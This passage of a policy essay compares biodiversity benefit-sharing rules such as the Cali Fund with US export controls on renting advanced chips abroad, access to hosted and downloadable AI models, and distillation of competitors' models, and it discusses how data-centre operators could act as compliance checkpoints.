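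Under the draft, the committee that oversees the Cali Fund could issue annual certificates to contributors for a transitional period, to give companies a reason to pay. These would show that a company had paid for a given year, unlike the Protocol's certificates of compliance, each of which concerns one grant of access. It is still unclear what a Cali Fund certificate would protect a company from. Companies want national authorities to accept the certificates so that they don't pay twice. The draft left existing national access rules untouched, but included a request that governments identify what they would have to change in their laws to recognise the certificates.

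It also allowed the committee to start distributing money before the 2028 meeting if the fund reached $150 million. That is about 21,000 times what the fund held in October. Half would go to developing countries and countries in economic transition, and half to indigenous peoples and local communities. The CBD Secretariat's closing press release listed nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding but didn't mention the Cali Fund.

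A levy would not achieve the US government's goal of keeping computing power from certain companies. But the idea of measuring the user instead of tracking each item also applies to chips, and a new US rule is similar.

### Renting chips that never move

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. A briefing from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. An inspector visiting the data centre would have found the chips in their racks with accurate papers.

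The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to bring remote access closer to the controls on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It does so indirectly, by requiring a licence for moving a chip or changing its use rather than for the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

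The rule also covers computing power supplied "indirectly", so an operator can't avoid it by renting out capacity through a middleman. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence even if its chips never move. Data centres that already had these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

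Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, would reach the threshold.

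The rule appears to add up the chips rented by all the relevant customers of a data centre. If an operator rents 500 H100s to one Chinese subsidiary and 300 to another, the two together cross the threshold, though neither does alone. The count also covers "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single whole. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. Each operator might correctly conclude that it needed no licence, and none would see the total of 2,800. The customer would find it hard to train a single large model across four sites, but could easily divide up experiments or use the chips to serve finished models.

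An amount of computing power just below the threshold is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The same run would take about five months on 760 H800s. Leading models in late 2026 need far more computing power, so the threshold probably restricts the largest projects.

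### What an operator has to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, and the companies that sell them chips, to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether those customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. Under US export law, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge when somebody deliberately avoids finding out. An operator who never asks who owns a customer therefore takes a legal risk.

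A careful operator would start with the customer's company registration and list of owners, then check whether they fit with where payments come from and where staff log in. A Singapore company would warrant more questions if a firm in Shenzhen paid its bills. These checks would work reasonably well against a subsidiary openly owned by a large Chinese company, but a shell company with a local director and no visible parent could pass them, as similar companies have passed sellers' checks.

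The operator may also have to know what the customer is doing. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. The exemption makes commercial sense because Chinese internet companies need many chips for this work, but somebody has to confirm that a cluster running recommendations isn't training a language model at other times. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses and how heavily those chips communicate with each other, but the customer may encrypt everything else.

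The control also requires an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it because those chips never left the United States. According to Wiley's briefing, the rule narrows the agency's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. The Commerce Department proposed customer checks for American cloud providers as a separate measure in January 2024.

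Operators may also dispute parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers as "significant but contestable". Operators who believe they acted lawfully may be slow to disclose records of those customers.

### Access to models

A company may not need to rent chips at all if it can use a finished model. It can do so in three main ways, which leave very different records:

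| Form of access | What the terms can cover | What a checkpoint could record | Where the record ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Who may use it, for what purpose, and resale | Account, owner, volume and content of requests | When the user saves the answers |
| Downloadable weights | Banned uses, naming, passing on the licence | At most, the first download | With the first copy |
| Distillation | A ban on training competing models | Suspicious patterns across accounts | When the training data leaves the accounts |

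With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and users send requests over a network. The provider's terms of service serve the same purpose as a material transfer agreement. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve. Like the US rule on rented chips, the extended ban takes into account who owns the customer as well as where the customer is located.

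Providers can also require identification. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check that may require organisations to show a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models. A provider that finds a breach can close the account within minutes, which ends the user's access to the model. No authority under the Nagoya Protocol can similarly cut off someone who already has a seed.

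These records may be deleted quickly, though. OpenAI's documentation has given 30 days as the normal period for keeping the logs it uses to detect abuse by business customers, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. There is a good privacy reason for this, since the logs may contain medical files or trade secrets. But exporters must keep their records for five years, while an investigator who asks a model provider about use months earlier may find only billing data. A rule could require providers to keep the customer's identity, ownership and monthly volume for longer and let them delete the content.

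A company that downloads a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model on its own machines without an account. Meta tried something close to a system of permits in February 2023, when it released its first Llama model to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta could pursue the leaker if it could identify them, but the people who downloaded the leaked copy had not accepted the terms.

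Later Llama licences allow wide distribution but require anyone who passes on the weights to include the licence, much like the plant treaty's pass-on duty. They also ban military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, but it had no account it could close to stop the researchers. The licence still matters to companies with lawyers and assets, so it probably has most effect on the users who least worry the US government.

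Some developers do not try to restrict how their models are used. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, and expressly allowed others to train models on its outputs, so a checkpoint would have no breach of use restrictions to look for.

US export law briefly had a category for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the category, so US law no longer has a licence resembling the Protocol's permit for sending a closed model's weights to a data centre abroad.

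### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer writes a large number of prompts, collects a stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's hosted model usually breaks the competitor's terms.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found three such campaigns, which it attributed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By its count, they involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed, so separate records of each customer would have shown little. Anthropic says it connected the accounts through their internet addresses and other technical traces, in some cases with help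 from industry partners. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, and it competes with the companies it accused.

The evidence suggests that a host with good logs can find organised copying without relying on users to declare it, which the Nagoya checkpoints have rarely done. But much of the copying had already happened by the time it was found. Closing an account does not recover the answers already sent, and the new model can run without the old one.

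Contracts are also a weak remedy. OpenAI's terms transfer to the customer whatever rights the company has in the output. A student may lawfully post thousands of answers on a public website, and a developer may later collect them for training. The developer has no contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't own the text. If a model describes itself as another company's, that is only a hint about where its training data came from, because the web is full of text written by other models. The Convention's members have similar difficulty deciding what counts as "indirect use" of sequence data.

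### The operator as checkpoint

A company that rents chips has to keep connecting to the operator's machines, whereas a company that has downloaded a genetic sequence never needs the database again. The operator can therefore stop the use if it isn't satisfied, which no one can do after a chip sale. Because it bills by the hour, the operator also knows roughly how much computing each customer uses, while a patent office or customs officer can't know how much a seed is used.

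An auditor could test these records against each other. Suppose a data centre has 4,000 H100s, which can supply 2.88 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. The operator reports that the chips were busy 90 per cent of the time, or about 2.59 million hours, but its customer invoices add up to only 1.9 million. The unbilled hours would keep about 960 chips running all month, which is more than the rule's threshold of about 760. The electricity company's meter would give a rough check on the reported use. This kind of audit gets information from somebody outside the arrangement, which the false papers in the smuggling cases were meant to prevent.

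Two things weaken the operator as a checkpoint. It earns money from the customers it is supposed to question, whereas a patent examiner loses nothing by asking. It may also know only its direct customer. If it rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore who sublets them, its records will list only the reseller. Its contract would have to require the reseller to name its own customers and pass on the same duty, and each further reseller would again raise the problem of the holder who never signed.

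A host government could reduce the first weakness by collecting totals itself. Malaysia, for example, could ask its approved data centres to declare each month how many chip-hours they supplied to customers from each home country. The declarations wouldn't need to name the customers, and officials could use them to choose which sites to audit. If Malaysia shared the totals with other host countries, officials could also see whether Chinese demand was spreading across many sites that each stayed under the threshold.

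Sequence data could in principle be hosted on terms similar to those for rented computing, so the contrast between them is partly a matter of choice. GISAID, a database that many laboratories use for influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not pass it to unregistered people. Some scientists have shared data there that they would not have posted in an open database. But in March 2023, GISAID suspended several researchers who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market where many early Covid-19 patients had worked or shopped, after accusing them of breaking its terms. It soon restored their access. Because a private host that can cut off smugglers could also cut off critics, an operator that checks customers for a government would need to offer some way to appeal.

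A customer who rents computing can copy out the trained model without anyone noticing, whereas removing chips would change the number in the building. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 is about 690 gigabytes and takes about an hour and a half to transfer at one gigabit a second. An operator who discovers the customer's real owner before that transfer can stop the training and keep the unfinished model from leaving. Afterwards, the operator can only refuse the next job, because the customer has a file that copies as easily as a gene sequence. It is therefore worth checking who owns the customer before the first chip-hour, and again whenever the customer's ownership or use changes during the run.
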